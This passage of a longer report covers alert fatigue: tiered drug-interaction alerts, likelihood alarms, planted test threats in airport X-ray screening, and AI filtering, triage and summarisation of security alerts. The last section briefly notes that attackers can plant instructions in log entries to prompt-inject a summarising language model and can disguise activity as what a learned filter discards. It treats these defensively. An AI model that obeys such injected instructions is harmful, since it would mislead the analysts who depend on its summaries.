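A randomised trial found that tailoring alerts to intensive care patients made prescribing safer. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts* (2024), units switched to these alerts at randomly assigned times. Nine units took part, and after switching they showed alerts only for drug combinations considered high-risk, according to *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a summary from AONL, an organisation for nursing leaders. The number of high-risk combinations that patients received fell by 12%, with a plausible range of 5% to 18%. *Drug–drug interactions in critically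 ill patients* adds that the trial included 9,887 patients, that intensive care stays became shorter, and that staff more often monitored the risky combinations properly.

In this trial, doctors gave fewer dangerous drug combinations after receiving fewer warnings. This is stronger evidence than a lower override rate, which a hospital can achieve just by deleting the alerts that doctors used to override. It is unclear from the trial whether doctors had more time for each alert or trusted it more.

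A hospital can instead keep its minor alerts but make them less intrusive. In a tiered system, alerts about the most dangerous drug combinations interrupt the doctor, while alerts about lesser ones appear as notes on the screen. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues of two hospitals, only one of which used tiers. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other. Some tiered systems block the order at the top level, which would also produce 100% acceptance, so the gap may be due more to blocked orders than to persuaded doctors. Other differences between the two hospitals may also have contributed.

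Alerts labeled "severe" are not always useful. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts from a hospital's "very severe" tier. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, so most of the overrides were probably reasonable. A single pairing of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for 49.8% of the alerts, so fixing the rule for it could have removed up to half the tier without affecting other warnings. The software also used too wide a time window when checking which drugs were prescribed together, and it ignored details such as patients' ECGs.

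Tiers also depend on someone's judgment of severity. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* recommends a universal framework for classifying interactions, which drug databases still lack. Until one exists, switching databases may change which warnings interrupt a hospital's doctors.

### Alerts that show how likely the danger is

A likelihood alarm shows how probable a condition is, whereas a tier shows how much harm it would do. An ordinary detector either alerts or stays silent, so a reading just over the threshold produces the same alert as an extreme one. A likelihood alarm has two or more levels of alert, such as amber for "possible" and red for "probable".

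Grading alerts by how likely they are to be correct mainly counters distrust, since people no longer have to treat every alert as equally reliable. It also helps with overload by showing them which alerts to check first. The detector in the threshold example could give an amber alert at its most sensitive setting and a red one at its strictest.

| | Alerts | True alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level of alert | 509 | 9.0 | 2% |
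| Red | 14 | 4.3 | 30% |
| Amber | 494 | 4.7 | 1% |

At two minutes each, a person could check all the red alerts in about half an hour and find nearly half the true ones. But if people learn to ignore amber alerts, they miss the rest. The result is then the same as using the strict threshold alone, except with 494 extra distractions. Splitting the alerts makes people more likely to ignore the amber ones, because those have an even lower PPV than the original mixture.

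Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed alarms that indicate how likely a signal is in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants performed a tracking task while they judged whether a set of numbers came from a signal or from noise. An automated monitor indicated the likelihood of a signal by colour or in synthetic speech. The displays helped people divide their attention between the two tasks, and using the extra information did not necessarily add to their mental load.

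Wiczorek and Manzey later compared likelihood alarms with ordinary ones in people who had a second task to do. Those with likelihood alarms reported more trust, complied more with alerts and did better on both tasks. When participants could check the raw data, they responded to alerts more accurately with either system. But checking reduced their work on the second task only with ordinary alarms, which suggests that people with likelihood alarms saved their checks for doubtful cases. Likelihood alarms worked best when people could also check the raw data.

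Hospital monitors already have yellow and red alarms, but the colors reflect urgency rather than probability. Ignoring yellow alarms, the lower level, would be dangerous. In one hour, McCauley and colleagues' observers recorded 179 yellow oxygen alarms, and 27 (15%) needed a response. Staff had silenced most of those by hand, so they were evidently still paying attention to yellow alarms. To decide what to do, a person needs to know both the probability and the harm, since a 5% chance of a stopped heart calls for a faster response than a 90% chance of a loose sensor.

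### Evidence beside the alert

Putting the evidence next to the alert relieves overload by making each check faster. If an analyst's check takes four minutes instead of ten, 120 alerts fit into a shift instead of 48. Having the evidence at hand also lets people judge an alert by that evidence instead of by the system's past accuracy. By the earlier calculation, faster checks are worth making over a wider range of PPVs.

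Such evidence helps people judge an alert only if it would look different when the alert was wrong. If a heart monitor signals that a patient's heart has stopped but the blood pressure trace is still pulsing, the heart is still beating and an electrode has most likely come loose. Drew and colleagues' reviewers used tracings like these to identify false alarms. A sentence explaining that the monitor has detected no heartbeat doesn't help, because it would appear whether or not the heart had stopped. The nurses in Bonafide and colleagues' study received only a room number and the word "monitor".

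Software that detects attacks often explains an alert by listing the features that contributed most to it, such as a login at 2 a.m. or a large transfer of files. The list doesn't show whether the activity was malicious, but it is still useful to an analyst who knows that backups run at 2 a.m. Another kind of explanation describes what would have prevented the alert, such as the same login from the employee's usual computer. In their survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) consider this kind particularly suitable because it suggests what to investigate next.

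People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them. The survey describes LogPrompt, a system in which a language model reads computer logs and explains its findings. Six experts gave its explanations average ratings of 4.19 to 4.50 out of 5 for usefulness and readability, even though the system was weak at detecting anomalies. Its F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alerts that are true, was at most 0.45 out of 1.

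A fair test of adding evidence to alerts would include wrong alerts and measure whether the evidence helps people reject them without also rejecting correct ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with chatbot answers, links to sources had this effect, while explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

### Planted test cases

Airport security officers look at thousands of X-ray images of bags and almost never see a bomb, so even attentive officers stop expecting one. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested how rarity affects searches by having people look for tools among other objects. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

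Airports respond with threat image projection, in which software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software then displays a message that the threat was artificial if the officer flags the bag, or that the officer missed it if they clear the bag. The officer then examines the original image in case the bag also holds a real threat.

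Planting fake threats in bag scans makes officers expect to find threats more often. If one bag in a million contains a bomb and the software adds a fake threat to one in a hundred, officers find something often enough to keep looking, and they learn immediately when they miss a planted threat. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. The bursts mostly made people more willing to report a target rather than better at seeing one, so planting should also lead officers to open more harmless bags. Planting doesn't reduce overload, since each planted threat takes time.

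The method also measures how often officers detect threats, since real threats are too rare to provide enough data. An officer who finds 16 of 20 planted threats scores 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 100 planted threats, the same score would narrow that range to 71% to 87%. Supervisors therefore need months of results before they can fairly compare two officers.

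The score applies only to the kinds of threat in the picture library. Officers may come to recognise familiar pictures or the traces of clumsy editing, in which case the score will overstate how well they would find a new weapon. Planted threats can also create a cry-wolf effect. If nearly every threat an officer finds is a test, a real one will look like a test too. The immediate message is therefore essential, because officers must treat a threat that remains on the screen without a message as real.

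Anthropic's dangerous permission prompts were also planted test cases, but each tester saw only one. An employer that planted them regularly would have to make sure approving one did no harm, and the extra prompts would add interruptions to a job that already has too many.

### Software that screens security alerts

Security teams increasingly use AI to process alerts before an analyst sees them. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of such systems and sorted the studies by stage of work. Filtering removes alerts that are probably harmless, triage ranks the rest, and correlation groups alerts that belong to the same attack. At the last stage, language models summarise incidents and answer analysts' questions.

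| Stage | Studies | Studies with evidence from real operations |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 11 | 5 |
| Triage | 26 | 2 |
| Correlation | 30 | 0 |
| Summaries and assistance | 20 | 2 |

The other 78 studies used public datasets, simulations or only preliminary evidence. Many public datasets contain raw network traffic rather than alerts, and most label events as attacks or harmless activity without recording what an analyst decided. A good score on these datasets therefore doesn't show whether a system would help an analyst.

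Filtering reduces overload most directly. DeepCASE, one of the systems tested on a company's real alerts, groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once. It reduced the analysts' workload by about 90%. Another system cut false positives by 53%. These results measure how many fewer alerts analysts have to read, but not whether they judge the remaining ones better.

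Filtering alone does not fix distrust. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one security centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or 10 in 100,000, were linked to real attacks. If a filter removes 90% of 100,000 alerts and loses 2% of the real attacks, a level the survey describes as typical for systems in use, analysts still face 10,000 alerts with a PPV of about 0.1%.

Many filters learn from analysts' past decisions, so they can learn the mistakes analysts make when tired. If tired analysts have been dismissing a certain kind of true alert, the filter learns to remove it, and analysts stop seeing it. Attackers can exploit this by making their activity resemble whatever the filter removes.

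**Triage** leaves every alert in the queue but changes the order, as Delphi's ranked list did. One of the systems tested on real alerts lowered the false-positive rate by 31%. It was trained on earlier days and tested on later ones, so it could not learn from data that would not yet exist in real use. Another system learns which alerts to pass to a human. It reduced these referrals by 37%, but only on standard datasets with simulated analysts.

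**Correlation** can turn hundreds of alerts into one incident. A suspicious email, a login from a strange computer and a large upload may each look harmless but together suggest data theft. The best systems reconstruct such sequences very accurately in tests, but 9 of the 11 representative studies relied on the same family of datasets. None of the 30 studies showed that analysts in a working security centre made better decisions when given reconstructed incidents. Linking alerts incorrectly could also hide a real attack inside an incident that looks routine.

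The clearest test of analysts' own decisions examined **generated summaries and assistance**. Microsoft gave some of 149 novice analysts its Security Copilot, an assistant based on GPT-4. Those with the assistant were 26% faster and 7% more accurate than those without it. They knew they had it, which may have affected how hard they worked, and experienced analysts might gain less. In another study, 45 working analysts sent GPT-4 3,090 questions over ten months, most often to understand or write commands. They used it to make sense of what they were looking at rather than to decide what to do, and the study did not measure whether their decisions improved.

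Language models that summarise incidents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, because an attacker can write instructions into a log entry. The classifier in Claude Code can avoid this risk by not reading such text, but a model that summarises logs has to read them.

An assistant also saves time only if people can verify its work quickly. Ndichu and colleagues suggest comparing the time an investigation takes by hand with the time it takes with AI:

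speed-up = manual time / (AI's running time + time to verify + time to switch between tools + remaining manual work)

Suppose an investigation takes an analyst 20 minutes by hand and 13 minutes with an assistant: 1 to get the answer, 5 to verify it, 1 to switch tools and 6 for the remaining work. The assistant then makes the analyst about 1.5 times as fast. If verification takes 13 minutes instead of 5, the total rises to 21 and the assistant slows the analyst down. An analyst under pressure can most easily recover that time by skipping verification.

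Filters are harder to supervise than assistants because analysts don't see the alerts that filters remove. In the example with 100,000 alerts, the 90,000 that the filter removes contain an average of 0.2 real attacks. If the 100,000 alerts arrive in one day, someone who re-examines 1,000 removed alerts every day will find a missed attack about once every 450 days. Planting simulated attacks among the incoming alerts would show much sooner how many attacks the filter removes and how many of the remaining ones analysts overlook, but only for the kinds of attack that somebody has thought to simulate.
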